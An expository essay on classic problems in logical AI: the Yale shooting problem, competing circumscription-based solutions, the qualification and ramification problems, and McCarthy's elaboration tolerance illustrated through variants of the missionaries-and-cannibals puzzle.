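Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, begin with a person who is alive in situation S0. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while, and then shoots the person, whom later writers called Fred (and sometimes made a turkey). Let holds(f, s) mean that fluent f is true in situation s, and let result(a, s) be the situation that follows action a. Slightly simplified, the theory has four axioms:

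1. holds(alive, S0)
2. ∀s holds(loaded, result(load, s))
3. ∀s [holds(loaded, s) → Ab(alive, shoot, s) ∧ ¬holds(alive, result(shoot, s))]
4. ∀f ∀a ∀s [holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, a, s) → holds(f, result(a, s))]

In the axioms, Fred starts out alive, and loading a gun makes it loaded. Shooting Fred with a loaded gun kills him, which counts as abnormal because he would otherwise have stayed alive. The last axiom is the default that facts persist unless something abnormal happens, and it replaces the long list of frame axioms that McCarthy and Hayes had feared. No axiom gives waiting any effect, because Hanks and McDermott meant it as a period when nothing of interest happens.

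Let S1, S2 and S3 be the situations after loading, waiting and shooting. Circumscription minimizes Ab and lets "holds" vary, as in the improved theory of the boat. If we count only the abnormalities in this sequence of events, there are two minimal models:

| Situation | Intended model | Unintended model |
|---|---|---|
| S0, at the start | Fred alive | Fred alive |
| S1, after loading | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded |
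| S2, after waiting | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun unloaded |
| S3, after shooting | Fred dead | Fred alive |
| The one abnormality | Ab(alive, shoot, S2) | Ab(loaded, wait, S1) |

In the unintended model, the gun unloads itself during the wait and Fred survives. Nothing in the story suggests this, but the model satisfies all four axioms. It is also minimal. A model with no abnormality is impossible, because the gun would stay loaded until S2 and axiom 3 would make the shot abnormal. The two models in the table have one abnormality each, and the abnormalities are different, so circumscription does not rule out either. It does rule out a model in which Fred dies during the wait, because the gun would still be loaded at S2 and the shot would add a second abnormality.

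Circumscription supports only conclusions that are true in both minimal models. In both, Fred is alive up to S2 and the gun is loaded at S1, but they disagree about S3, so the theory implies only that Fred is either alive or dead then.

Researchers already knew that two default rules can conflict, as they do for Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. In the shooting story, a single rule conflicts with itself when applied at different times. If we apply it to the wait first, the gun stays loaded, so the shot must be abnormal. If we apply it to the shot first, Fred stays alive, so the gun cannot have been loaded at S2 and the wait must have been abnormal. Hanks and McDermott got the same two outcomes from Reiter's default logic and from McDermott's own nonmonotonic logic, and again after replacing the situation calculus with a different notation for time, so the fault did not lie in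 any one formalism.

### McDermott's case against the logical approach

McDermott had been a prominent advocate of logic in AI, but he withdrew his support in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987). The approach he abandoned was to write down what people know in a formal language before writing the programs that use this knowledge. He argued that this makes sense only if much of thinking is deduction, since otherwise the written sentences do not determine what an agent should conclude from them. He thought that most thinking was not deduction. For example, a person who works out how an empty soda cup got where it is goes beyond deduction, and people make plans without proving that they will work. Nonmonotonic logic was an obvious reply to this objection because its inventors had designed it to go beyond deduction, but the shooting problem was evidence that it did not do what they wanted.

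The journal printed the paper with commentaries. In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, Doyle (1987) largely agreed that most reasoning is not deductive, but found McDermott too pessimistic in thinking that researchers could now only start programming. Doyle saw a default as a preference for making a certain assumption, and argued that researchers can specify an agent's preferences and plans in advance, just as they can its beliefs. In *Searching Beyond Reason*, Bobrow and Stefik (1987) argued that McDermott had understated the problems with logic.

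McCarthy had seen an earlier report on the problem and written to Hanks and McDermott about it in January 1986. In his message, kept with his *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"* (1986), he expressed surprise that they drew such general conclusions from so little evidence. He thought that all three logics might handle the story with revised axioms, perhaps axioms that treated causes as things. He wrote that to show logic could not do it, someone would have to find a general property of the reasoning that logical systems lack. He added that this had happened once before, when researchers discovered they needed nonmonotonic reasoning.

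By October, McCarthy could report in his *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986) that his group had produced two formalisms that solved the problem. He also answered the point about plans, arguing that people do something very like proving that a plan will work within a model of the situation, but need other kinds of reasoning to set up the model and convince themselves that it fits the world well enough. This seems right, but it concedes a good deal to McDermott, because the qualification problem is largely about whether the model fits the world, and McCarthy allowed that deduction is not enough to establish that.

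### Putting the earliest assumptions first

One way to eliminate the unintended model is to make the default assumptions in the order in which events happen. The reasoner first assumes that loading is normal, then that waiting is normal, and only then considers the shot. By that point the gun is loaded, so the shot has to be abnormal. Yoav Shoham called the resulting models, in which abnormalities occur as late as possible, chronologically minimal. By this criterion, the abnormal shot at S2 is preferable to the abnormal wait at S1.

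Ordinary circumscription cannot express this preference, because it compares models only by whether the abnormalities in one are a subset of those in another. Shoham devised a separate logic for it. Vladimir Lifschitz instead extended circumscription to minimize a predicate one point at a time. In this story, a point is a combination of a fact, an action and a situation, and a formula in the theory specifies which points are minimized first.

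Hanks and McDermott already knew of both proposals and were not satisfied. Circumscription had been attractive because a single, general rule was supposed to minimize predicates in the right way for every problem. Now anyone formalizing a problem had to work out the right conclusions by other means and then look for an axiom that would produce them. They argued that the right conclusions came from the preference for late abnormalities, and that being able to write this preference as a circumscription axiom added little. They also pointed out that the preference is sometimes wrong. If several years pass between the wait and the shot, it is reasonable to assume that the gun is no longer loaded.

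Chronological minimization causes a more serious problem when people reason backwards from an observation. In an example that Henry Kautz published in 1986, a driver parks a car and later finds it gone. Suppose this takes a night, which is represented as nine one-hour waits. Ordinary circumscription gives nine minimal models, each with the theft in a different hour, so it implies only that someone took the car during the night, which is all the driver knows. Chronological minimization puts the abnormal event, the theft, as late as possible, so it implies that the thief came in the last hour, for which there is no evidence.

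The same thing would happen with an unexpected qualification. If a boat that was sound last week will not float today, chronological minimization implies that the damage happened just before someone tried to use it. A traveler who believed this might look for the cause in the wrong place. In *Logic in AI*, McCarthy (1986) was willing to give earlier events priority for the time being, but he wanted a more general solution, noting that people sometimes need to reason about the past from the present.

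### Minimizing causes

Lifschitz found a simpler approach, which was to minimize something else. Lifschitz (1987), in *Formal Theories of Action (Preliminary Report)*, minimizes causal connections between actions and changes, where earlier theories had minimized abnormal events. McCarthy reproduced the axioms for the shooting story in an appendix to *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1987). Apart from the facts about S0, the main ones are:

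causes(load, loaded, true)

causes(shoot, loaded, false)

causes(shoot, alive, false)

precond(loaded, shoot)

The first three list what each action does to each fluent, and the fourth makes a loaded gun a precondition of shooting. A definition then states when an action a succeeds in a situation s:

success(a, s) ↔ ∀f [precond(f, a) → holds(f, s)]

An action succeeds if all its preconditions hold. If a successful action causes a fluent to be true or false, the fluent has that value in the next situation. Every other fluent keeps the value it had.

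Circumscription minimizes "causes" and "precond", so the only causal connections and preconditions are the ones listed. Waiting is not listed as a cause of anything, so the gun stays loaded, the shot succeeds, and Fred dies. In the older theory, the unintended model was minimal because unloading the gun during the wait avoided an abnormality later. In this theory, unloading the gun does not remove any causal connection, because the general fact that shooting causes death holds whether or not anyone fires a loaded gun. A model in which the wait unloads the gun needs a fourth causal connection, so it is no longer minimal.

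Andrew Baker reached the same result in 1989 while keeping the abnormality predicate. He let the function "result" vary in place of "holds", and added axioms to guarantee that all the relevant situations exist, whether or not any action leads to them. In one of these situations, Fred is alive and the gun is loaded. Shooting there is abnormal in every model, even if the story never reaches that situation, so again a model can't avoid the abnormality by having the gun become unloaded. Vo and Foo (2011), in *Reasoning about Action*, count this among the successful solutions, but regard the need for extra axioms as a sign that circumscription must be adapted to each domain.

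Lifschitz presented his method as a solution to both the frame problem and the qualification problem. His case is good for the frame problem, and he also applied the method to a world in which blocks can be moved and painted. His treatment of qualifications is less complete. Minimizing "precond" lets an author list only a few preconditions, since the reasoner assumes that there are no others, and adding another takes only one more sentence. This answers the complaint that the list has no end, but the reasoner must still check the conditions on it. If someone adds the precondition that the victim of a shooting must be unprotected, the theory no longer implies that the shot will succeed unless it also contains or implies that Fred is unprotected. The prediction is lost even though no one has suggested that Fred is wearing a bulletproof vest.

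McCarthy liked the solution but wrote that it remained to be seen whether people could write down a large body of common sense knowledge in this way "without getting other unpleasant surprises". His caution was reasonable, since the shooting problem had gone unnoticed for years in theories that seemed to work. McCain (1997), in *Causality in Commonsense Reasoning about Actions*, recounts how researchers in the early 1990s tried to move beyond testing each proposal on a few examples. Erik Sandewall classified families of problems, and Michael Gelfond and Lifschitz defined small languages for describing actions. Researchers could then prove that a formalism gives correct answers for every problem of a certain kind.

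### A potato in the tailpipe

The problem of Fred and the gun is about which facts persist. Michael Thielscher showed that a similar fault affects assumptions about whether actions succeed. In his example, a potato in a car's tailpipe prevents the engine from starting. Drivers do not normally check for potatoes, so a theory should let them assume that there is none. But suppose that someone puts a potato in the tailpipe and then tries to start the car. Let Ab(a, s) mean that something prevents action a from working in situation s. A simple version of the theory is:

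¬Ab(insert, s) → clogged(result(insert, s))

clogged(s) → Ab(start, s)

¬Ab(start, s) → running(result(start, s))

Inserting the potato clogs the tailpipe unless something prevents it, and the engine starts unless something, such as a clogged tailpipe, prevents it. The tailpipe is clear in S0, and S1 is the situation after the attempt to insert the potato. These assumptions have two minimal models. In the one we expect, the potato goes in and the engine does not start, so the only abnormality is Ab(start, S1). In the other, the potato fails to go in for no reason and the engine starts, so the only abnormality is Ab(insert, S0). Researchers call models like the second anomalous.

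Solving the frame problem does not rule out this model, because every fact in it persists as it should. The model is wrong only in that the insertion fails. The fact that potatoes are easy to insert does not help either, because the theory already includes it in the usual form, as a default.

McCarthy's 1986 notes contain a blocks-world example of Lifschitz's with the same structure. A program tries to put block A onto block B, and then B onto block C. It cannot move a block that has something on top of it, so if the first action succeeds, the second fails. Again there are two minimal models, and in one of them the first action fails for no apparent reason. McCarthy explained why being more careful with these axioms would not help. Let a1 and a2 mean that the first and second actions succeed. The connection between them is a1 → ¬a2, which is logically equivalent to ¬a2 ∨ ¬a1 (where ∨ means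 "or"). This formula is symmetric in the two actions, and so are the other axioms. Any method that depends only on which models make the axioms true will therefore treat the two actions alike. The missing information is that the success of the first action is a reason for the second to fail, while the failure of the second is not a reason for the first to succeed. McCarthy concluded that a theory must take into account the direction in which its rules are written, or use a notation that mentions causes explicitly.

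Thielscher's 1996 *Causality and the Qualification Problem* takes the causal option. It treats whether an action is qualified to succeed as a fluent, like whether the gun is loaded. The reasoner assumes that every action is initially qualified, as far as the facts about the initial situation allow. After that, an action can become disqualified only if something causes it. In the tailpipe story, nothing known about S0 counts against inserting the potato or starting the car, so both are initially qualified. Inserting the potato therefore succeeds and clogs the tailpipe, which causes starting the car to become disqualified. The reasoner rejects the anomalous model because, in it, inserting the potato is disqualified from the beginning without any fact to support this.

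This approach does more for the qualification problem than Lifschitz's treatment does. The driver can know that a potato in the tailpipe stops the engine and still assume, without looking, that there isn't one. The rule for starting the car stays short, and no one has to check the tailpipe before applying the rule. If a neighbor reports seeing a potato there, the driver withdraws the prediction that the car will start. This answers both of McCarthy's complaints, that the list of qualifications is endless and that checking it is laborious, as long as the task is to predict what will happen.

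Explaining a failure is harder. Suppose the car started at noon but will not start at one o'clock, and no event was recorded in between. The fault was absent at noon and no known event caused it, so a theory with only the assumptions described so far would contain a contradiction. The theory must also allow for events that the reasoner does not know about. If no one had tried the car at noon, the theory would be consistent, but the reasoner would have to conclude that the fault had been there all along. This is the opposite of the error that chronological minimization produces with the stolen car, and it is no better supported.

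### Preconditions that follow from constraints

A second line of research tried to shorten the list of preconditions by deriving many of them from general facts about the world. In *Reasoning About Action II* (1988), Ginsberg and Smith proposed leaving most preconditions out of the rules for actions. A program would first compute the result of an action as though nothing could go wrong, then check this result against constraints on which states of the world are possible. If the result violated a constraint, the program would conclude that the action could not succeed.

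Suppose there are 100 blocks on a table and no two can be in the same place. A traditional rule for moving a block needs 99 preconditions, one for each other block that might be in the way. With this method, a single constraint replaces all 99. If the program tests moving block A to block B's place, it computes a state with both blocks there, finds that this is impossible, and rejects the move. The constraint also applies to actions added later, such as pushing or throwing a block, without new preconditions.

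However, some constraints produce indirect effects and do not forbid anything. McCain gives an example in which a single constraint does both. Fred, here a turkey, can walk only if he is alive:

walking → alive

A turkey named Fred must be alive to walk. If someone kills him while he is walking, he stops walking as an indirect effect of the killing. If he is already dead and someone tries to make him walk, the same constraint forbids the action, so the attempt fails rather than bringing him back to life. A program that computed only the direct effects of an action, then ruled out the action if the result violated the constraint, would get the second case right and the first wrong. It would compute that Fred was dead but still walking after the killing, and conclude that no one can kill a walking turkey.

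In 1994, Fangzhen Lin and Reiter distinguished ramification constraints, which produce indirect effects, from qualification constraints, which add implicit preconditions to actions. Vo and Foo point out that the form of a constraint doesn't show which kind it is. The Fred example is harder still, because labeling the constraint as one kind or the other doesn't work when the same sentence has to act as a ramification constraint for killing and a qualification constraint for walking.

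McCain again solves this by stating what causes what. He replaces the constraint with a causal law, ¬alive ⇒ ¬walking, which means that whenever Fred is dead, something causes him not to be walking. Unlike with ordinary implication, we cannot take the contrapositive and infer that walking causes Fred to be alive. An action is impossible if it would imply a change that nothing causes. Killing Fred implies that he stops walking, and the law provides a cause for that change, so the action is possible. Making a dead Fred walk implies that he comes back to life, which nothing causes, so the action is impossible. Both the indirect effect of killing and the precondition for walking therefore follow from one law.

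The constraints approach mainly shortens the rules, since it can replace many preconditions with a few facts that people would want to state anyway. But it does not deal with conditions that no one has thought of, because the constraints are also a list, and the program assumes that an action will succeed if it violates none of them.

### The narrower question and the original one

Vo and Foo make this objection more generally, arguing that Lin and Reiter solved only a special case of the qualification problem and that several later proposals inherited the same narrow definition. These proposals derive preconditions that are already implicit in the theory. McCarthy's original question also covered conditions that are not in the theory. In the shooting story, these range from a bulletproof jacket to an alien that interferes with the bullet. A solution has to let a reasoner assume that no such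 obstacle exists, and correct that assumption if it turns out to be wrong.

Vo and Foo consider a 1998 proposal by Patrick Doherty and Jonas Kvarnström the closest of the earlier ones to McCarthy's intention. It uses circumscription to assume by default that actions are possible, and combines this with rules about how fluents depend on each other. In one of its examples, the only stated preconditions for boarding a plane are having a ticket and being at the gate. A passenger puts a gun in a pocket at home and then travels to the airport. The gun travels too, as an indirect effect of the journey, and prevents the passenger from boarding. The attempt to board also has a new indirect effect, which is that the passenger is arrested. Because ramifications and qualifications can produce each other, a theory that treats them separately may miss some of both.

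Doherty and Kvarnström also distinguished strong qualifications, which rule out success, as the gun does, from weak ones, which only make success uncertain. If a passenger arrives drunk, for example, the airline may or may not let them board, so a sensible theory will not predict either outcome. The leak in the small theory of boats was a weak qualification. A planner needs both forms because a strong qualification is a reason to drop the plan, while a weak one may only be a reason to find out more or have an alternative ready.

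Vo and Foo also criticize this work, and a later version of Thielscher's theory, for attaching qualifications to whole actions. Firing a gun normally makes a loud noise, empties the cartridge, and kills the victim. If the victim is wearing a bulletproof jacket, only the death is prevented. A reasoner who treats the jacket as preventing the action of shooting will wrongly conclude that there is no noise, and one who ignores the jacket will wrongly conclude that the victim dies. Vo and Foo therefore use a separate assumption for each effect, so that a reasoner can give up one and keep the others. They also include dummy actions, which stand for events the reasoner does not know about. These can explain why a gun turns out to be unloaded after a wait, or why a car that worked at noon will not start an hour later.

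The criticism seems correct and also applies to the rowboat, since a boat with a small leak may carry its passengers across but ruin their luggage. However, these finer assumptions, like the abnormality predicate, do not identify what went wrong. A dummy action does not either, since it records only that something happened.

### Stating only the important preconditions

Reiter took a more practical course. In his 2001 textbook *Knowledge in Action*, he stated the important preconditions of each action and ignored the minor ones. His solution to the frame problem, published ten years earlier, is equally direct. For each fluent, an author writes down exactly what can make it true or false. For the gun, the axiom is:

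loaded(result(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ (loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ shoot)

The gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action was loading, or the gun was already loaded and the action was not shooting. Waiting is different from shooting, so a loaded gun stays loaded after waiting. This conclusion follows by ordinary deduction, which doesn't involve comparing minimal models, so unintended minimal models don't arise.

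Reiter treated preconditions in the same way. Varzinczak (2014), in *On Action Theory Change*, gives the example of a coffee machine that takes tokens. With Poss(a, s) for "action a is possible in situation s", the axiom is:

Poss(buy, s) ↔ token(s)

An agent might be given the axiom that it can buy coffee if and only if it has a token. With only the left-to-right half, the agent would know that it needs a token but could never conclude that it can buy coffee. The right-to-left half allows that conclusion by asserting that nothing else matters. This is false, because a blackout or a rusty, stuck arm could stop an agent that has a token.

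This course solves the half of the problem that concerns use and does not attempt the other half. The agent has one condition to check, and a program can reason efficiently with such axioms. Vo and Foo call the underlying assumption action omniscience, meaning that actions always succeed when the theory implies that they will. They argue that every solution to the frame problem that relies on ordinary deduction has to make this assumption. It may be sensible for an engineer who knows the machine and can choose which failures to ignore, and who is therefore working in what McCarthy called a bounded informatic situation.

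During a blackout, a reasoner who had assumed only by default that buying was possible would withdraw the assumption. An agent with Reiter's axiom, however, would have a token but be unable to buy coffee, which contradicts the axiom. Deduction cannot resolve the contradiction, so someone has to change the theory. Varzinczak developed methods for doing so by weakening a law about an action while changing as little as possible of the agent's earlier beliefs.

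## Elaboration tolerance and what it demands of a theory

After a blackout, an agent with Reiter's axiom for the coffee machine needs someone to change its theory. If the theory is built so that one extra sentence about blackouts is enough, anyone who knows about the blackout can supply it. Otherwise, someone who knows the theory in detail has to find and rewrite the affected axioms. McCarthy wanted theories that people could extend without such knowledge. He worked on this goal, elaboration tolerance, from the early 1980s until at least 2003.

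### From a complaint to a list of puzzles

The complaint behind elaboration tolerance predates the term. In *Representation of the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem* (1972), McCarthy wrote that Amarel's three numbers were "not the problem but the solution". The essay instead tries to state the facts of the puzzle using sets. M is the set of three missionaries, C is the set of three cannibals, and rowing moves one or two people to the other bank. McCarthy admitted that these axioms were still too specific to the puzzle to count as general knowledge.

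By 1983 McCarthy had named elaboration tolerance and formulated a rule for it. People should be able to extend a description by adding sentences, without withdrawing old ones or, worse, changing what the terms mean. He noticed that his own situation calculus broke this rule. It treats moving a bowl of sugar as a single step from one situation to the next, so it has no way to express that some sugar spilled on the way.

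The term first appeared in print in *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence*, where McCarthy described the usual way of teaching programs as "education by brain surgery". A programmer has to find the right place in the program and change it without damaging anything else, whereas a teacher can tell a student a new fact without knowing how the student's mind works.

In *Notes on Elaboration Tolerance and Reifying Contexts*, McCarthy (1988) contrasted the idea with the standard textbook advice to decide which phenomena and concepts matter before building a model. A statistician, for example, chooses a sample space, and a logician chooses predicates and functions. McCarthy thought AI could not work this way, partly because whoever builds a general database cannot foresee what its users will need. In ordinary life, he wrote, the relevant facts "cannot be decided in advance".

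His example was a program that plans airline travel. The simplest version uses only the schedules and prices in the Official Airline Guide. It cannot take into account that a summit is about to start in Moscow, which might lead an experienced travel agent to route the traveler through another city. It also cannot take into account that the traveler has friends in London and would rather spend the night there, or has never flown before and speaks no English. A travel agent could act on any of these facts after hearing a single remark.

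The fullest account is *Elaboration Tolerance* (McCarthy, 2003), which McCarthy presented in January 1998 and later revised. It calls a formalism more tolerant the more convenient it is to change facts written in it "to take into account new phenomena or changed circumstances". McCarthy gave no formal measure of convenience. In *Modular-E*, Kakas, Michael and Miller later proved formal results about tolerance for one specialized logic of actions and applied them to the qualification problem. McCarthy's standard of comparison was English, together with its speakers' background knowledge. People who hear that there is an oar on each bank will agree on what the new puzzle is and on whether a proposed solution works, even if none of them can repeat the original wording.

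A program that solves only one puzzle shows little, since it could simply print the eleven crossings. McCarthy therefore listed about twenty altered versions and required a program to solve them all using the same general knowledge of rivers and boats. Some versions change the number of people or the size of the boat. Others add a bridge, an island, or a cannibal who may steal the boat.

### Hats and other irrelevant things

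The easiest elaborations add details that don't affect the plan. In one, the six travelers wear different hats, which they can exchange. The reasoning behind the old plan should remain valid, and in a theory made of sentences it usually does, because adding a sentence about hats doesn't change the sentences about boats.

Finding the plan may still become harder. Six people can wear six hats in 720 ways, and a program that considers every exchange has to establish that none of them helps. McCarthy thought it should be possible to tell the program to look for a solution without exchanging hats. But hats are irrelevant only by default. He pointed out that one could add a rule that the largest cannibal will not eat the smallest missionary if the missionary is wearing the right hat.

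In another version, two parties are crossing the river too far apart to affect each other. Solving both puzzles together should take little more work than solving each separately. A program that treats them as one puzzle has 32 × 32 = 1,024 combined states to search, while two separate searches have 64 in total.

McCarthy called the underlying property conjunctivity. In the section *A Lot of Concepts* of *Concepts of Logical AI*, he gives the example that adding facts about Lincoln's assassination should not affect what one can infer about Mendel's roughly contemporaneous experiments with peas. Nonmonotonic reasoning makes this harder to guarantee, because any new fact might cancel an old conclusion. One remedy is to limit which additions can cancel conclusions. In the logic of *Extending Classical Logic with Inductive Definitions*, adding a case to an existing definition can do so, but adding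 a new definition or axiom cannot.

### Adding the oars twice

A new precondition is more demanding because it has to interfere with the old plan. Suppose there is an oar on each bank, and one person can cross with one oar but two people need two. A cannibal can row over alone, pick up the second oar and bring it back. The travelers can then follow the original plan, making thirteen crossings in all.

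Amarel's three numbers cannot represent this information. *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions* reformulates the puzzle five times, each time making it easier to solve, but Amarel was not trying to make it easier to change. To include the oars, someone has to add a fourth number that counts the oars on the starting bank, including any in the boat when it is there. The puzzle then starts at 3311, and the cannibal's errand takes it to 3200 and then to 3312.

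Most of the rest has to change too. The number of possible states rises from 32 to 96. The five possible boatloads become seven, because a lone rower can take one oar or both, while a pair always needs both. The goal becomes 000 followed by any number of oars. Only the test for whether cannibals outnumber missionaries stays the same. When McCarthy wrote out Amarel's version in set theory, every sentence was a definition about numbers and none mentioned a boat or a river, so a new sentence about oars would have nothing to connect to.

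McCarthy's version in the situation calculus is about groups of people who cross from one bank to another. In simplified notation, two of its sentences are:

¬Ab(cross(g, b1, b2), s) → people(b2, result(cross(g, b1, b2), s)) = people(b2, s) ∪ g

crossable(g, s) → 0 < size(g) < 3

The symbol ∪ combines two sets. The first sentence means that when group g crosses from bank b1 to bank b2, its members join the people on b2, unless something is abnormal about the crossing. The second means that the boat can take only one or two people. To require oars, an author adds:

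size(g) > oarsInBoat(s) → Ab(cross(g, b1, b2), s)

A crossing is now abnormal if there are more people in the group than oars in the boat, so two people need two oars to cross. Other new sentences have to state where the oars are at the start and describe the action of putting one in the boat, but all the old sentences stay as they were. The program has to receive the new sentences before it starts its nonmonotonic reasoning, or it will already have assumed that nothing is wrong with the boat.

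McCarthy found the oar sentence "a bit ad hoc" and pointed out that it fails if the boat can hold three. Three people outnumber the two oars, so the sentence makes their crossing abnormal and the extra seat useless, even though two oars are enough to row three people across. The sentence gave the right answers for the smaller boat only because one person needs one oar and two people need two. An author who expected larger boats could have written that any group of two or more needs two oars, but an elaboration-tolerant theory should not require its author to foresee such changes.

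The larger boat causes a second problem. McCarthy wrote the new capacity as a single sentence:

crossable(g, s) → 0 < size(g) < 4

Adding this to the theory has no effect, because the old limit of two is stricter and still applies. Someone has to remove the old limit, unless its author wrote it as a default.

The same thing happens when one of the missionaries is Jesus Christ, who can walk on water. McCarthy first handled this by rewriting the limit so that it did not count Jesus. He called this "brain surgery" because it depends on knowing the exact form of the old sentence. He then proposed adding a sentence instead, under which any group that can cross can still cross if Jesus joins it. He thought this was a cheat because the sentence doesn't mention walking on water.

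The added sentence also conflicts with the boat's limit as McCarthy had written it. If two ordinary missionaries could cross together, they could also cross with Jesus, but that makes three people, which the limit forbids. The theory therefore implies that no two ordinary people can cross together, which is absurd. McCarthy remarks that which elaborations a theory tolerates depends on what it treats nonmonotonically. This explains the difference from the oars, since the rule about crossing had an exception clause that the oar sentence could use and the limit on the boat had none.

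### Four missionaries and four cannibals

Changing a number is harder than adding oars, though it seems simpler. In English, one can say that there are four missionaries and four cannibals, which makes the puzzle unsolvable. Adding that statement to a logical theory that already sets each number at three produces a contradiction. Circumscription cannot resolve the contradiction, because it selects among the models of the facts, and contradictory facts have no models.

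For the time being, McCarthy accepted "minor brain surgery" to replace certain occurrences of the number 3. The limit on the boat also contains a 3, which has to stay the same. Changing it to a 4 would let the boat carry three people, and the unsolvable puzzle of four missionaries and four cannibals would become solvable. McCarthy suggested that people avoid this mistake by treating the original puzzle as an object they can talk about. "Change the numbers to four" is an instruction about an earlier statement, and a listener understands which numbers it means.

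A plan is enough to prove that a crossing is possible in the altered puzzle, but proving that it is impossible requires a condition that is true at the start, false at the goal, and kept true by every action that doesn't lead to disaster. Sometimes there is a shorter proof. For example, if the missionaries cannot row, the puzzle is impossible because every solution to the original puzzle at some point requires two missionaries in the boat. McCarthy counted a formalism's inability to express the best argument as a lack of elaboration tolerance.

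Amarel's approach handles this kind of change better. He also described a general puzzle with N missionaries, N cannibals and a boat for k people, so a user can set N to 4. McCarthy acknowledged that tolerance is fairly easy to achieve when a theory has separate components and the elaboration only changes the values of some of them. One formalism can therefore be more tolerant than another of some kinds of change and less tolerant of others.

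Belief revision, the study of how to change a body of beliefs when new information conflicts with it, is an obvious source of help. McCarthy thought that belief revision systems ought to make the correct change, but that they were designed to answer a different question. They start with a sentence to add or remove and work out what happens to the other beliefs. In elaboration tolerance, one starts with the desired effect and asks what to add or change to get it, and this may include changing the language itself. Amir (2001) connected the two subjects in *Toward a Formalization of Elaboration Tolerance*, which appeared in a volume on belief revision and considered deleting axioms as well as adding them.

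An example from McCarthy's colleague Tom Costello shows why the revision is difficult. Suppose that one author writes that the boat holds two people, and another writes that it holds one fewer than the number of missionaries. Both authors state that there are three missionaries and three cannibals. Each theory implies everything that the other does, so they are logically equivalent. Now someone changes both numbers to four:

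| | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
| Stated capacity of the boat | Two | One fewer than the missionaries |
| Capacity with three missionaries | 2 | 2 |
| Capacity with four missionaries | 2 | 3 |
| Can four of each cross? | No | Yes |

McCarthy concluded that translating English into logic and keeping only the logical consequences can lose the information that determines the effect of an elaboration. Any method of revision that considers only what a theory implies will treat the two theories alike, and so will be wrong about at least one of them. *Notes on Formalized Contexts* (McCarthy, 1986) had already remarked, at its end, that generalizing a context requires theories to have structure beyond logical equivalence. The example of the two block moves had the same problem, since logically equivalent forms of a rule obscured which action's success was a reason for the other to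 fail.

McCarthy himself made a mistake about one of the altered numbers. He wrote that with a boat for three, four missionaries and four cannibals could cross but five of each could not. Joohyung Lee showed that five can, and McCarthy added a correction in September 2003. One plan, in Amarel's notation, takes eleven crossings:

551 → 520 → 531 → 510 → 521 → 220 → 331 → 030 → 041 → 010 → 021 → 000

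McCarthy understood the altered puzzle correctly and only misjudged whether it had a solution. A program using Amarel's numbers could have settled that question almost instantly. People are good at understanding what has changed in a puzzle, but a simple search program is better at working out the consequences once someone has set up the new puzzle for it.

### A cannibal who becomes a missionary

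Some elaborations change the form of a theory's sentences. In one version, three missionaries alone with a cannibal can convert him. The original theory has a predicate such as missionary(x), whose truth for a given person never changes. With conversion, the predicate needs a second argument for the situation, as in missionary(x, s), and every sentence containing the old predicate has to be rewritten.

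The conversion can make a working plan fail. In the standard solution, three missionaries are alone with a cannibal after the fourth crossing. If they convert him, but convert no one else and keep to the old plan, the eighth crossing leaves one missionary on the starting bank with two cannibals.

One precaution is to give every predicate a situation argument from the beginning. McCarthy was tempted by this but suspected it would lead to an infinite regress, although he could not say exactly how. The problem is worse in languages whose grammar makes missionaries and cannibals separate types of object, because no sentence can then describe someone changing from one to the other.

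Children seem to get past this difficulty. In McCarthy's example, a baby first uses "mother" as the name of one person, then for adult women in general, and later for a relation between two people. He wrote in 1987 that no language yet existed in which a sentence could change a predicate from one argument to two. *Notes on Elaboration Tolerance* (McCarthy, 1988) distinguishes this kind of change from expanding an abbreviation. If the fuller form was there from the start, a program can expand the shorter one when necessary, but the baby has no two-place version of "mother" to expand.

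### Damage, leaks and walking on water

In another version, the boat may be damaged at any time and have to return to the left bank for repair. The original theory represents only the situations before and after each crossing. Amarel's notation gives the boat's position as 1 or 0, so it cannot represent a boat in the middle of the river. Someone extending the theory has to split the crossing into parts while keeping the simple rule for crossings on which nothing goes wrong.

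McCarthy called this going into detail, and he distinguished an action's details from a program's subroutines. Running a program means running the particular subroutines it calls, but saying that someone crossed a river does not imply any particular smaller actions. The details include rowing and perhaps bailing with a rowboat but are different with a motorboat, so a general theory of crossing rivers cannot list them in advance.

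If the boat leaks and needs bailing during the crossing, a theory must represent concurrent actions. In the basic situation calculus, result(a, s) covers only one action at a time. If rowing and bailing are separate steps, no one bails while the boat is moving. McCarthy expected this puzzle to show the limitations of some versions of the situation calculus.

A related problem arises when Jesus is one of four missionaries who must cross with four cannibals in a boat for two. The travelers first move three cannibals to the far bank. Then two ordinary missionaries row over while Jesus walks on the water beside them, so three missionaries reach the three cannibals together. If the boat went first, two missionaries would face three cannibals, and if Jesus went first, he would face them alone. The plan works only if the theory can describe both movements as happening at once.

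McCarthy wrote that he did not know how to formalize the puzzle in the situation calculus so as to tolerate all, "or even most", of the elaborations on his list, and he left the list as a challenge to other researchers. The axioms he did provide used chronological minimization to avoid the Yale shooting problem, an older method that works only if the program has no information about the future. They therefore could not handle an elaboration such as a report that the travelers will be on the far bank by nightfall.

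### The charge that concepts are fixed

The harder puzzles support a general objection to the approach. Formalizing anything requires choosing a vocabulary, which commits the author to a fixed set of concepts that experience may later show to be wrong or too few. Adding sentences cannot fix this if they must use the same concepts. This criticism is associated with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, although McCarthy's drafts attribute it only to people who "despair" of AI. The 2003 paper credits Dreyfus and others with emphasizing that physical skills depend on background knowledge that people cannot put into words. McCarthy added that the same is true of purely symbolic work, since mathematicians and stockbrokers cannot fully describe their skills either.

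He took the objection seriously. In 1986 he called it a fundamental difficulty that no one had ever expressed common sense knowledge in a really general way. Special assumptions always crept in and usually turned out to be too narrow for the next problem. He was less patient with researchers who responded by abandoning logic. In his view, they tended to adopt another formalism that was just as limited, with limits that were harder to see because it was unfamiliar.

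McCarthy replied by making the assumptions behind a sentence something a program could reason about. In the 1988 draft, a database contains holds(p, c), which means that sentence p is true in context c, rather than p alone. A context is an object, like a boat or a situation, and it covers both factual assumptions and the meanings of words. In an ordinary context, "penguin" refers to a bird that cannot fly, but in another it might be a brand of cigarettes. A program uses the ordinary context by default and can move to another one if it learns that the usual assumptions do not apply.

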